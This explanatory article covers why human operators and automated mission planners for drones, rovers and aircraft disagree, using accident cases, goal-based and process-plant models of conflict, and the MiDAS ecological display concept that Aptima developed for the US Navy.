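# When Operators and Automated Mission Planners Disagree: Different Definitions of Error and the Displays Meant to Reveal Them

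## Automated mission planners and the people who supervise them

An automated mission planner is software that turns goals and constraints into routes, task assignments and timings for drones, aircraft, ground robots or spacecraft. A human operator sets the goals and approves, changes or overrides the resulting plan. The operator may prefer a different action from the one the planner selects, even when both are working properly. This can happen because the operator judges a plan by the mission's purpose, while the planner ranks it using formulas and rules that designers wrote earlier, usually without the specific mission in mind. It therefore helps to define error separately for each agent, as the gap between the actual situation and that agent's goal, measured by that agent's own criteria. Under this definition, the same plan can contain a serious error by the operator's criteria and none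 by the planner's.

An accident at Edwards Air Force Base in California on 6 December 1999 is an early and well-documented case. Global Hawk, a large US reconnaissance drone that flew from a stored plan, developed a temperature problem in its avionics bay and returned early. Congested air traffic forced it onto a secondary contingency plan, according to RAND's study of the programme, *Innovative Development*. It landed without trouble, and the crew commanded it to taxi. The plan had set a taxi speed of 155 knots, about 287 km/h, so the aircraft accelerated, could not make a turn and ran off the runway, and its nose gear collapsed.

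Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, traced that number to the planning software. Its developers had fixed the descent speed at 155 knots, and the software assigned that speed between any two consecutive waypoints whose altitudes differed by more than a set amount. They had not foreseen that two taxi waypoints, both on the ground, could differ enough in altitude to trigger this rule. The crew did not know the speed was in the plan.

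Sources give different causes for this accident. Liang (2000) reported in *Air Force* that the accident board blamed a software glitch. Williams holds that the software performed as designed. *Innovative Development* calls it a mission planning failure, because nobody had validated the taxi commands for that contingency. Test staff were working on five or more mission plans at a time, each of which took weeks or months to prepare with their tool, and the Air Force squadron that did much of the work said afterwards that it had expected a breakdown. These accounts are largely compatible. The rule worked as written in a case its developers had not anticipated, and nobody performed the check that might have caught the result.

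### The planning loop

Ukraine's army now uses a small, fast version of the same arrangement to carry supplies. As the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes it, the operator marks an area on a map and the software calculates routes for a whole group of drones so that they do not collide. The drones fly themselves, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. Most mission planning follows some version of this loop:

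1. The operator enters goals (deliver here, photograph that) and constraints (no-fly zones, latest arrival time, fuel on board).
2. The planner generates candidate plans, discards those that break a constraint, scores the rest and proposes the one with the best score. It can rarely try every possible plan, so "best" usually means best among those it searched.
3. The operator reviews the proposal and accepts it, edits it, rejects it, or changes the goals and asks again.
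4. The vehicles carry out the plan.
5. Operator and planner both watch for reasons to replan. The planner compares incoming data with thresholds in its program, such as a battery level or a missed arrival time. The operator watches for anything that bears on the mission, including things no sensor reports.

Disagreement can surface at the review, or in flight when only one side has a reason to replan.

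### What the formula counts

The scoring in step 2 needs an objective function, the formula by which a planner scores plans. A weighted sum is a common form. Take an imaginary cargo drone whose planner counts the percentage of battery a route uses, *b*, and the minutes it spends within range of enemy fire, *e*:

$$J = w_b\,b + w_e\,e$$

A lower *J* is better. Suppose two routes survive the constraints, and the designers have set the battery weight to 1.

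| Route | Battery used | Minutes exposed | Score if exposure weight is 2 | Score if exposure weight is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 40% | 6 | 40 + 12 = 52 | 40 + 30 = 70 |
| Detour | 55% | 2 | 55 + 4 = 59 | 55 + 10 = 65 |

With a weight of 2 the planner proposes the direct route, and with a weight of 5 the detour. The switch comes at 3.75, where 40 + 6*w* equals 55 + 2*w*. The weight is in effect a price: somebody decided how many points of battery a minute under fire is worth. An operator who would pay more than that will look at the direct route and find a mistake in it, although the arithmetic contains none. (A plain weighted sum also has no notion of "too much". Enough saved battery can pay for any amount of exposure, and a designer who wants an absolute limit has to write it as a constraint.)

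Suppose the direct route passes over a hidden friendly position, and the operator does not want drones drawing attention to it. Neither *b* nor *e* changes, so *J* does not change either. Raising the exposure weight might produce the detour, but only because of the enemy fire. If the hidden position were under the detour instead, the same adjustment would send the drones over it. The formula has no term for concealment, which is a different problem from giving it too little weight. Operators can fix this only if the planner lets them add a constraint or a term and they think to do so. The operator states some goals to the planner and holds others without stating them, while the designers build in others. A plan can serve one of these kinds of goals at the expense of another.

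Faulty data can cause similar damage even when the formula or rule is sound. Williams describes the November 2000 crash of the Fire Scout, a US Navy robot helicopter. Ground handling had damaged its antennas, so its radar altimeter read two feet while it hovered at 500 feet. When commanded to land, it descended two feet, and the control software registered a landing and shut down the engine. That rule took altitude into account but used a wrong value, whereas Global Hawk's rule was itself flawed because an altitude difference between waypoints triggered the descent speed even when the aircraft was on the ground.

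### Supervisory control and levels of automation

Researchers call the operator's role supervisory control. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues, 2007) uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition, in which a person intermittently gives commands to, and receives feedback from, a computer connected to the system under control. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) lists, in order, the five jobs Sheridan gave the supervisor: plan the course of action, instruct the machine, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the outcome.

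Cummings and colleagues describe the work of operating a drone as nested loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft in stable flight, the next handles navigation (waypoints, times on target, no-fly zones), and the outermost manages the mission and the sensors. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too, and an operator who has to fly the aircraft by hand has little attention left for anything else. Automating the inner loops shifts the operator's work towards the decisions in the outer ones. In 2007, Cummings and colleagues thought automation generally could not make these decisions because they need judgement and experience.

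How much the operator still decides is a matter of degree. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far. It distinguishes four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out), so a system can automate the analysis heavily and leave the choice to a person. For the choice itself there is a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the human. Mission planners mostly sit in the middle:

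- **Level 4:** the computer suggests one option.
- **Level 5:** it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, an arrangement also known as management by consent.
- **Level 6:** it carries out its suggestion unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time, or management by exception.

Whether management by consent or management by exception works better seems to depend on the operator's workload. In experiments by Ruff and colleagues, reviewed by Cummings and colleagues, management by consent produced the best performance, the best situation awareness and the most trust with up to four drones. But it requires a decision every time, and in other studies performance fell sharply as workload increased. Cummings and Mitchell found that management by exception could help operators who were scheduling tasks for several vehicles. It saves them work by treating silence as approval, which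 also makes it dangerous.

### Two ways for a review to fail

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without enough checking, makes an operator more likely to accept a bad plan. During the war in Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system ran under management by exception, which meant it would fire unless its crew vetoed the engagement within about 15 seconds. It shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings and colleagues count this as automation bias, but they also note that the displays were confusing and often incorrect and that the crews lacked training, so bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

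Laboratory experiments isolate the effect better. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which an automated aid diagnosed faults and was occasionally wrong; about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. In a simulation of armed drones by Dunlap and colleagues, operators began to approve the system's usually correct proposals automatically, and the drones destroyed more objects that were not targets under higher levels of automation. The habit is understandable. If a planner is right 95 times in 100, an operator who approves everything unread is also right 95 times, but gets no practice at finding the five errors.

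The opposite failure is to reject a good plan. The operator sends the drone on a longer route, or spends ten minutes rebuilding a sound schedule by hand. Ruff and colleagues found that trust fell as reliability fell and as the number of vehicles grew, and Cummings and colleagues conclude that operators can handle fewer vehicles with systems they distrust. Wrongful rejections are also hard to find afterwards, because nobody learns how the rejected plan would have gone.

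When the planner recommends a route the operator would not have chosen, it may have accounted for a headwind that the operator overlooked, or the operator may know about a hidden position that is missing from the planner's data. The two situations can look the same on the screen. To tell them apart, the operator has to find out why the planner ranked that route first.

Transparency is the extent to which a display makes that possible by showing what the planner proposes, why, and with what expected result and uncertainty. A line on a map shows only what the planner proposes. If the display also listed battery use and exposure for both routes in the table above, the operator could follow the ranking and notice that concealment was missing from the list. *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the Perseverance rover, describes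 a tool called Caspian that replays a drive from the rover's own data and shows its human planners why the rover chose one path over other options. Because the replay takes place after the drive, it can only help with later drives.

To prevent accidents like Global Hawk's, Williams first recommends keeping the pilot more aware of what the aircraft is going to do and making sure the pilot can step in. A speed printed beside each taxi leg would have been a first step. But Williams also warns that people who work alongside automation get worse at detecting its errors and at taking over by hand, so a pilot may not be able to use the extra information well. Each added number also takes time to read. Ecological displays, which draw the constraints of the work directly on the screen, are one attempt to show more without adding reading time.

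### More vehicles per operator, and language models as planners

The more vehicles one person supervises, the less time they have to review each plan. If each drone needs a new plan every ten minutes and a proper review takes one minute, ten drones take up all of the operator's time. With twenty, the operator must halve the review time or let some plans through unread.

Experimental estimates of the limit vary with how much the automation does. Cummings and colleagues put it at five armed drones for a mission against enemy air defences. They give twelve for Tomahawk missiles that handled their own flight and navigation, though Chen and colleagues give sixteen, citing the same experiment. For *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 specialists in unmanned systems and found that existing tools did not meet even operators' needs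 at the time, when they mostly watched vehicles and sensors. Supervisors of several missions would have to watch goals and progress instead.

Armed forces are going ahead with automated mission planners. The US Department of War announced on 19 November 2026 that it had advanced its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine credits its group-control system with doubling one battalion's cargo deliveries within a month. The ministry does not report how often operators overrule the system's routes.

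Language models have also begun to draft plans. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along waypoints set by Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes the process. JPL engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude analysed overhead images, joined ten-metre segments into a path, critiqued and revised its work, and wrote the commands. The engineers then ran the plan through a simulation that modelled over 500,000 variables and reviewed the result. They estimate that this method will halve the time they spend on route planning.

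An operator can tell a language-model planner about a hidden position in ordinary words, without waiting for a programmer to add a term to a weighted sum. But a language model has no list of terms that an engineer can print out and check for omissions, as a weighted sum does. It can give reasons for a route, but those may not be what produced the route.

Missing data also remains a problem. When the rover drivers reviewed Claude's plan, they consulted ground-level camera images that, according to Anthropic, Claude had not seen. The images showed sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers changed the route there. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) states that the AI used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. However, the only inputs it names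 are orbital images and terrain-slope data.

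## Why Navy operators questioned their planner: goals that only one side counts

In 2005 the US Navy had capable software for planning a flight before take-off, but little that could change the plan once the mission had begun. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) describes planning tools with large databases that could not keep up with events, so people had to rework the plan when something unexpected happened. The Intelligent Autonomy programme of the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds the Navy's science and technology, aimed to automate that rework.

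The Office of Naval Research's *Autonomous Operations*, a fact sheet on the wider effort, lists the programme under the aim of minimising human intervention. Charles River Analytics, one of the contractors, describes the related goal of moving operators from controlling vehicles to supervising them, with as many vehicles per operator as possible. Steinberg, in *NAWCAD S&T Abstract*, gives the target as five to ten vehicles of three to five types, all run from one control station. About a dozen companies, universities and Navy centres took part. One of them, Draper Laboratory, simulated a mission with four underwater vehicles and two aircraft, in which the operator could guide how the planner handled risk. The Navy also had seven operators evaluate the programme's software.

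*Human-Automation Collaboration in Dynamic Mission Planning* (Linegang, Stoner and colleagues, 2006) summarises a programme review that Billman, Cristina, Balmer and Warner presented on 17 August 2005, including lessons learned about the operator's interface. It reports that experts in these missions sometimes questioned the plans and the vehicles' behaviour. They had difficulty stating mission parameters in the form the software required and understanding how and why it arrived at its plans. The summary gives no counts and describes no disputed plan, so it is unclear how often the experts were right to object.

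A commander might order a crew to find out what is in a harbour and stay out of sight. An experienced crew would fill in much that the commander left out, but the planner needs a search area, a deadline and a minimum distance from each radar. It cannot use "stay out of sight" until somebody turns the phrase into numbers.

### Two sets of goals

Linegang and colleagues, who worked for the contractor Aptima and the University of Iowa, explained the experts' objections with a model from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that measure an error and act to reduce it. A thermostat, for example, compares the room's temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off. In their model, two agents make such comparisons at once.

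It follows the usual planning loop, in which the operator sets the goals and later reviews the plan, and both sides watch for reasons to replan. Linegang and colleagues trace the conflict to the goal-setting step, because the two sides come away from it with different lists of goals:

- **Explicit goals** are on both lists, because the operator has stated them to the planner. The paper's example is identifying threats in a region.
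- **Implicit goals** are only on the operator's list. A commander may want to avoid alerting the enemy and never tell the planner so.
- **Pre-programmed goals** are on the planner's list because its designers put them there. The example is minimising fuel consumption.

The paper presents this as a diagram, but it also fits into two lines of algebra:

$$E_{\text{operator}} = e_{\text{explicit}} + e_{\text{implicit}}$$

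$$E_{\text{planner}} = e_{\text{explicit}} + e_{\text{pre-programmed}}$$

Each *e* is the error measured against one kind of goal. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the explicit error and leaves the implicit error minus the pre-programmed error. On this account, operator and planner disagree because the operator has goals he or she never stated to the planner, and the planner has goals its designers built in. They may still agree on some missions. On a long patrol, for example, the operator may care about fuel as much as the designers did, so an implicit goal matches a pre-programmed one.

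Both complaints from 2005 fit the model well. The experts would have had trouble putting their implicit goals into the planner's terms, and the planner's pre-programmed goals would have shaped plans for reasons the experts could not see. But Linegang and colleagues knew of the complaints when they built the model, so the fit does not test it.

Developers may have made such hidden goals more likely by leaving the interface until after they had decided what the planner would optimise. In AFCEA's *Military Considers the Human Factor in Independent Robots*, Steinberg, who by then was managing later ONR projects on the same problem, recalls that developers used to concentrate on making a good system and have someone add an interface afterwards.

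### One pass or two

An invented case shows how the two lists lead to different plans. An operator tells a planner to have a drone search an area that contains one hidden threat. The drone can fly over once or twice, and either plan satisfies the explicit goal of searching the area. The designers have built in a penalty of 0.1 per kilogram of fuel. The operator wants to miss as few threats as possible but has not told the planner the penalty for a miss, *M*.

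| Plan | Fuel burned | Fuel cost | Chance of missing the threat | Total cost, counting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 100 kg | 10 | 20% | 10 + 0.20*M* |
| Two passes | 180 kg | 18 | 4% | 18 + 0.04*M* |

The planner and the operator each choose correctly by their own measure. The planner counts only fuel, so it proposes one pass, which uses 10 instead of the 18 needed for two. The operator wants two passes because they count only misses, and the second pass cuts the chance of a miss from 20% to 4%.

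When both fuel and misses are counted, the second pass adds 8 in fuel and lowers the expected cost of a miss by 0.16*M*, so it is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than 50. If a miss costs 30, the totals are 16 for one pass and 19.2 for two, so the planner's proposal is better. If a miss costs 100, the totals are 30 and 22, so the operator is right. The operator's measure is as one-sided as the planner's, because someone who counts only misses should keep asking for more passes as long as each improves the odds at all and fuel remains.

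Linegang and colleagues expect the mismatch to grow once the vehicles start carrying out the plan, because the planner keeps choosing actions that serve the goals on its own list, while the operator responds to a different list. Suppose the mission covers four such areas with one threat in each, and missing one threat doesn't affect the chance of missing another. After the first area, the chance of having missed a threat is 20% with one pass and 4% with two. After the fourth, it is 59% with one pass and 15% with two, so the gap has grown from 16 percentage points to 44. Over the same four areas the planner has saved 320 kg of fuel, so by its measure the mission is going well and no new plan is needed.

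Intervening may not end the disagreement either. If the operator orders a second pass over the third area, the planner counts the 80 kg of extra fuel as an error. It may then compensate by taking a shorter route home that passes a radar the operator wanted to avoid but never mentioned.

The mismatch grows when the two lists of goals favour opposite actions, but it does not have to grow. Flying slowly, for example, might save fuel and also make a drone harder to hear, so the planner would reduce the operator's error without having a term for it. Linegang and colleagues derive the growth from their model and do not measure it. Their proposed remedy, a display called MiDAS that shows information relevant to all three kinds of goals, depends on the same reasoning.

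### When both sides have the same goals

The explicit goals cancel out in the subtraction only if the operator and planner measure them the same way, which requires the same weights, data and model of how the world works.

The simplest case is a difference in weights. Suppose the planner does count missed threats, but assigns each a penalty of 40, while the operator would assign 60. The second pass is then worth 6.4 under the planner's weights and 9.6 under the operator's. The penalty for the fuel is 8, so the planner skips the pass and the operator would make it. This is still a dispute about goals, but sorting the goals by who counts them does not reveal it, because both sides count both goals. A later system, OPS-USERS, handles such disputes by letting the operator change what the planner optimises.

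An operator and a planner can also agree on the goals and all the weights but still want different plans. The first row of the table below is the original case. In the other rows, both sides count fuel as before and set the cost of a miss at 100. "Worth" is how much the second pass lowers the expected cost of a miss, and it has to exceed 8 to justify the fuel.

| Source of conflict | Operator | Planner |
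|---|---|---|
| Goals | Counts only misses. Wants two passes. | Counts only fuel. Proposes one. |
| Data | Has just heard a report and puts the chance that a threat is there at 80%. Second pass worth 12.8, so two. | Has not received the report and uses 20%. Second pass worth 3.2, so one. |
| Model of the world | Thinks that whatever hid the threat the first time will probably hide it again, so a second look only cuts the miss rate from 20% to 16%. Worth 4, so one. | Treats the passes as independent, so the miss rate falls from 20% to 4%. Worth 16, so two. |
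| Authority | Wants two passes and takes the controls to fly the second. | Also favours two, and is already turning the drone the other way to begin. |

In the third row, only the operator wants to save fuel. An observer who knew only the two choices might wrongly assume that the operator cared less about threats than the planner did.

A broken sensor can give the operator and the autonomous system different data, as when Fire Scout's altimeter read two feet at a height of 500 feet. Their data can also differ when every sensor works. *Left shifting analysis* describes the human and the system as each running a separate cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, possibly at very different speeds, while exchanging information.

 

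*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) locates many team failures where these two cycles meet. A planner that updates every few seconds may have replanned several times since the operator last looked at the screen.

**Models of the world.** *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a safety analysis method to AI, uses the term "process model" for a controller's understanding of the thing it controls. A human controller's process model can be wrong about an AI system's capabilities, past behaviour or goals. Errors about goals overlap with the account by Linegang and colleagues, because an operator who does not know that the planner minimises fuel has a faulty model of the planner. One disagreement can therefore belong to two categories.

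*Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of human-AI conflict for teams whose high-level goals are well defined. Even then, the human and the AI may use different algorithms, or the same algorithm with different weights on the evidence. For example, a person and a program checking an email for fraud might both look for spelling mistakes and a forged sender address, but give the spelling different weight.

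In one of their own experiments on such weights, participants learned how strongly different cues indicated a security threat, then judged whether a human figure was one. They could see some cues, while a human or AI partner reported others from sensors. Participants weighted the evidence fairly rationally overall, but they gave some cues, including signs of aggression, less weight when the partner reported them than when they were visible. An operator with the same habit could want exactly what the planner was designed to achieve and still reject a sound plan because its main justification came from a sensor.

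**Authority.** Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, treat conflicts over who is in control as a distinct problem that can affect the operator's thinking and awareness of the situation. *Authority management in human-robot systems* ties such conflicts to resources that both agents can control, such as a drone's steering or camera, and describes a controller that can reassign authority over a resource when a conflict arises. Matthews and colleagues point out that people resist taking orders from robots, and that conflict can follow if a machine takes over a role people consider theirs. An operator might therefore reject a route they would have chosen themselves because the planner began flying it without their approval.

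### Conflict in process plants

Research on refineries and chemical plants defines the problem differently. *Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (Wen, 2023) defines human-AI conflict as a difference between operator and AI in how they observe, interpret or act on one or more variables. "AI" here includes control systems with a sensor, a controller and an actuator. The doctoral thesis *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict* (Wen, 2023) gives the example of a tank that separates oil from gas. Sand in the crude oil can foul the level sensor, so its reading differs from what the operator observes. The operator and the control system may then interpret the situation differently and take opposing actions. A conflict can also begin at the interpretation or action stage.

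Wen names four causes: sensor faults, cyberattacks, human errors and sabotage. The first two distort the machine's observation, $x_A$, and the others distort the human's, $x_H$. If both would otherwise observe the same true value, the difference between them is

$$x_A - x_H = f_S + f_C - f_H - f_I$$

where the terms on the right are the distortions from sensor faults, cyberattacks, human errors and sabotage, in that order. With no distortion, the difference is zero.

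This formula shows nothing wrong in the original one-pass case. The operator and planner have the same fuel figures and miss rates, and they interpret them the same way. Only their actions differ, by one pass. Wen's definition counts this difference as a conflict, but none of the four causes explains it, because every component is working and nobody has made an error or attacked anything.

The measure of severity has a similar gap. Wen proposes $e^d - 1$, where *d* is the distance between the two sides' positions. This formula leaves out the penalty for a missed threat, which decides who is right in the invented case. If *d* is one pass, severity is about 1.7 whether that penalty is 5 or 5,000.

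The role of goals in Wen's work is unsettled. The thesis abstract lists contradictory goals among the things that can lead to conflict. Yet when Wen compares types of conflict, people in conflict with each other have different goals, whereas a human and a machine differ over "the same task". The formulas also assume a shared task. That makes sense in a plant where the operator and controller are both meant to keep the oil at a certain level, but much less sense for a naval mission whose commander has left half the goals unstated. Wen and Khan (2024) kept the division into observation, interpretation and action in their work on resolving conflicts, *A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems*.

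The thesis also cites Castelfranchi's goal-based definition of conflict, which requires contradictory goals, agents who are aware of the contradiction, and a need to choose. The Navy case may not meet the second condition, because the planner has no information about the implicit goals and the operator may not know about the pre-programmed ones. By this definition, there might be no conflict until somebody noticed the contradiction.

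Wen's approach works better in cases that the goal account explains poorly, such as the Boeing 737 Max crashes, one of Wen's main examples. Incorrect data from a sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow caused an automated system to push the aircraft into a dive, and the automation prevented the pilots from recovering manually. A hidden goal isn't needed to explain this, since the pilots and the system's designers all wanted the aircraft to fly safely. Bad data started the conflict, and the pilots' lack of effective authority made it much worse.

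Linegang and colleagues' model also doesn't cover some cyberattacks, because it assumes that the operator and the automation share the same explicit goals. Wen includes attacks that change a setpoint, the value that a controller works to maintain. Such an attack replaces one of the controller's explicit goals, while the operator still holds the original.

Disputes over authority remain difficult in both accounts. Wen argues that AI should not take priority over people at present, because it makes no value judgements, but concedes that without priority it cannot resist human sabotage. As a compromise, Wen suggests promptly referring conflicts to another person outside the human-AI system, though a drone operator with seconds to decide would rarely have time to do this.

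Operators who misjudge the source of a conflict can also make the planner worse. The operator in the data row of the table has heard a report that the planner lacks. Both put the cost of a miss at 100, and the planner proposes one pass. Entering the report would raise the planner's estimate of the chance of a threat to 80% and change its proposal to two passes. But an operator who thinks the planner sets the cost of a miss too low may keep raising it instead. Once the cost passes 250, the planner will propose two passes here, and the problem will seem solved. It will also propose two passes over every other area where the chance of a threat really is 20%, even though one is enough at the true cost of a miss.

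## MiDAS: a mission display built from an analysis of the work

Operators would be less likely to adjust the wrong setting if their screens showed which facts had shaped a plan. MiDAS, short for Mission Displays for Autonomous Systems, was an attempt to build such a screen for the US Navy. In the proposal summarised in Navy STTR's *Mission Displays for Autonomous Systems (MiDAS)* (2005), Aptima promised that operators would easily understand changes to a mission and be able to assess the reasons for them. (STTR stands for Small Business Technology Transfer, a programme that pays small companies to develop research.)

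Aptima began designing MiDAS with Cognitive Work Analysis (CWA), a method that derives design requirements from the constraints of the work rather than from how people now do it. Interface designers often start by asking experienced users what they need, but CWA made sense for the Navy because few people had yet supervised a mixed group of vehicles through an automated planner.

### Cognitive Work Analysis

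The method came from research on nuclear safety. In the early 1960s, Jens Rasmussen's group at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark could make extremely reliable reactor equipment, yet accidents still happened. *Cognitive Work Analysis* (Naikar, 2011) recounts that the group examined 29 nuclear cases and 100 from air transport. Human error accounted for about three quarters of the accidents. People made these errors in unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated, so no procedure covered them. In nearly every case, they could have coped if they had known the state of the system.

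The group then studied how people reason about complex equipment. Rasmussen and Jensen asked six professional technicians to think aloud while looking for faults in eight types of electronic instrument. The technicians moved back and forth between what the equipment was for and what it was made of, and between the whole machine and its parts. They usually considered the whole machine when thinking about purposes and one component when thinking about physical matters.

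Rasmussen, and later Kim Vicente, turned findings like these into a method with five phases. The examples in this table apply the phases to an imaginary drone mission.

| Phase | What it examines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Work domain analysis | Purposes, priorities, functions and physical resources | Secrecy, cameras, fuel, weather |
| Control task analysis | What has to be done | Replanning after a new radar appears |
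| Strategies analysis | The different ways of doing it | Sending the nearest drone, or the one with the best camera |
| Social organisation and cooperation analysis | Who does the work and how they share it | The planner proposes routes and the operator approves them |
| Worker competencies analysis | The perception and thinking the work demands | Judging at a glance whether a route is safe |

Aptima proposed a full CWA, but the 2006 paper by Linegang and colleagues reports only the work domain analysis and the display concepts they drew from it.

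### The abstraction hierarchy

Work domain analysis describes the limits on people's actions without specifying the actions themselves. In *Work Domain Analysis*, Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan (2005) use a house as an example. Somebody who watches a family come home will probably record that they use the front door, but may never see them climb through a window after forgetting their keys. A floor plan of the doors and windows shows both ways in, along with any that nobody has needed yet, which is why the method suits events that designers cannot foresee.

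The analyst arranges the results in an abstraction hierarchy, a map that links purposes to physical objects through a series of levels, usually five. The house examples below come from Naikar and colleagues. In the last column, the purposes come from MiDAS, and the other entries illustrate what the levels below might contain.

| Level | House | Coastal surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purposes | Shelter, wellbeing | Intelligence, asset preservation, secrecy |
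| Values and priority measures | Enough leisure time, income above expenses | Targets photographed, risk of losing a drone, time exposed to detection |
| Purpose-related functions | Meals, rest, housework | Searching, hiding, returning to base |
| Object-related processes | Cooking, sleeping, laundering | Camera range, fuel consumption, the effect of fog on visibility |
| Physical objects | Rooms, stove, beds | Drones, cameras, enemy radars, islands, clouds |

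A reader can start from any entry on the map. The linked entries one level up give the reason for it, and those one level down give the means of achieving it. For example, the drone hides to limit the time it is exposed to detection, and it can hide because fog reduces visibility.

One purpose can have several means. In the house, a stove, an oven or a microwave can each produce a meal. One object can also affect several purposes. At sea, fog may help keep a drone secret, while a storm could destroy it, so an operator who changes the plan because of the weather has to consider both secrecy and survival.

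The hierarchy has a second dimension, which runs from the whole system to subsystems to components. This dimension lets a designer show a single summary first and the details on request, much as Rasmussen's technicians moved from the whole machine to one part.

### Turning the hierarchy into a display

In ecological interface design, designers use the hierarchy to decide what a screen must contain, and a theory of human behaviour to decide how to show it. Rasmussen distinguished three kinds of behaviour. People steer a car largely without thinking (skill), stop at a red light because they know the signal (rule), and work out how long an unfamiliar journey will take by reasoning about distance and traffic (knowledge). Reasoning takes the most effort, but it is the only one of the three that helps much in new situations.

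Naikar gives a design principle for each kind:

- For skill, people should be able to act directly on the objects on the screen.
- For rules, each constraint in the work should have its own visual form, so that people can recognise it without calculation.
- For knowledge, the screen should preserve the information and links in the hierarchy, so that people don't have to hold them in memory while they reason.

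None of this dictates a particular appearance, so two designers could begin with the same hierarchy and produce quite different screens. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018), by one of the approach's developers, criticizes the question in its title because "ecological interface" refers to a process for exploring the work and finding useful ways to represent it.

### The blue and red boundaries

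Aptima applied the method to intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance missions in which mixed groups of unmanned vehicles fly and sail in coastal waters. Linegang and colleagues identified three competing purposes. Gathering intelligence generally draws vehicles towards the enemy, while preserving the vehicles and keeping the mission secret generally pull them away. The bottom of the hierarchy contains concrete facts, such as the physical characteristics of things in the area and the vehicles' capabilities and endurance.

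The main display concept is a map with two boundaries. The blue one shows where the enemy could detect a vehicle. It combines the range and lines of sight of enemy sensors with available light, weather and physical barriers. The red one shows where a vehicle could be lost. It combines the range of enemy weapons with dangerous weather and the vehicles' range and endurance limits.

The operator can also "drill down" into the red boundary to see its component parts on the same map. In the paper's example, these are several enemy threat areas in the centre, bad weather at the bottom left, and limits on the vehicles' range at the bottom and top left. Linegang and colleagues suggest that further steps might let the operator assess the risk from a single threat and change how sensitive the planner is to it.

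Suppose a drone has to photograph a boat, and the planner sends it on a long detour around an island. The operator sees that the direct line to the boat crosses the blue boundary but not the red one. The detour therefore avoids detection, but the drone would probably survive the direct route. If the boat's crew has already spotted another drone, secrecy may no longer be worth the delay, and the operator can tell the planner so.

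If the direct line crosses the red boundary instead, the operator opens the boundary to find the cause. A missile battery is a good reason to keep the detour. If the cause is a storm that should pass in twenty minutes, it might be better to wait. If the problem is range, the operator can give the job to a drone with more fuel. The line on the map is the same in each case, so without the boundaries the operator would have to guess which response was right.

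Linegang and colleagues also consider a conflict that an operator could cause without noticing. At the start of a mission, the operator may tell the planner not to cross either boundary. Later the operator may be willing to cross the blue one, while the planner still follows the original instruction. The display would help by showing that the plan was still avoiding detection, which the operator no longer cared much about. The fault would lie in an outdated explicit goal, which the operator could correct immediately.

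Fuel is a harder case. A planner may be programmed to save it, but in the display concepts fuel matters only when a vehicle might run short. A drone with a full tank could search an area twice without coming close to its range limit. If the planner proposes only one pass because each kilogram of fuel counts in its score, neither boundary explains why, since the display shows fuel only as a limit.

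The boundaries also depend on what the Navy knows about the enemy. An undetected radar adds nothing to the blue area, and the paper does not discuss how to draw a boundary around a radar whose position is uncertain. An operator might trust a clear coloured line more than the data justify. Naikar lists missing, noisy and faulty sensors among the unresolved problems of ecological displays in general.

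### Why not give experts what they ask for?

Linegang and colleagues argue that a display designed around the information experts consider most relevant would probably make conflicts with the planner worse. Experts would mostly ask for information about explicit goals, and perhaps some about implicit ones. They would have little reason to ask about a fuel penalty they do not consider when planning a mission. A display built from their requests would make the planner's pre-programmed goals even less noticeable.

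In the one-pass case, such a display might show the ground the drone had searched and the chance that it had missed a threat. The operator would then have better evidence against the plan but still no explanation for it. That could be a poor basis for a decision, because one pass is sometimes the better choice.

The argument holds against designers who treat experts' initial requests as a complete specification, but it is weaker against human-centred design in general. After their complaints of 2005, the Navy's experts might well have said, if asked what they needed, that they wanted the planner's reasons.

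Cook and Smallman hold that to support future supervisors, designers have to anticipate how supervisors' tasks will change. This approach is human-centred but looks beyond present habits. Flach, Vicente and colleagues (1998), in *An Ecological Approach to Interface Design*, also take a milder view than Linegang and colleagues. They consider the ecological approach more comprehensive but give user-centred design an important supporting role within it. Even Aptima's proposal to the Navy described MiDAS as "operator-centered".

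### What the experts thought of it

Linegang and colleagues showed the concepts to several groups of experts. Some groups heavily criticized features that others highly praised. Experts who knew the Navy's planning software were generally positive, though they pointed out notable problems with the interface. Those who knew it less well found the same problems and also objected to some of the underlying ideas, such as grouping information from categories that are traditionally separate. The researchers did not report how many experts took part or which features they disliked.

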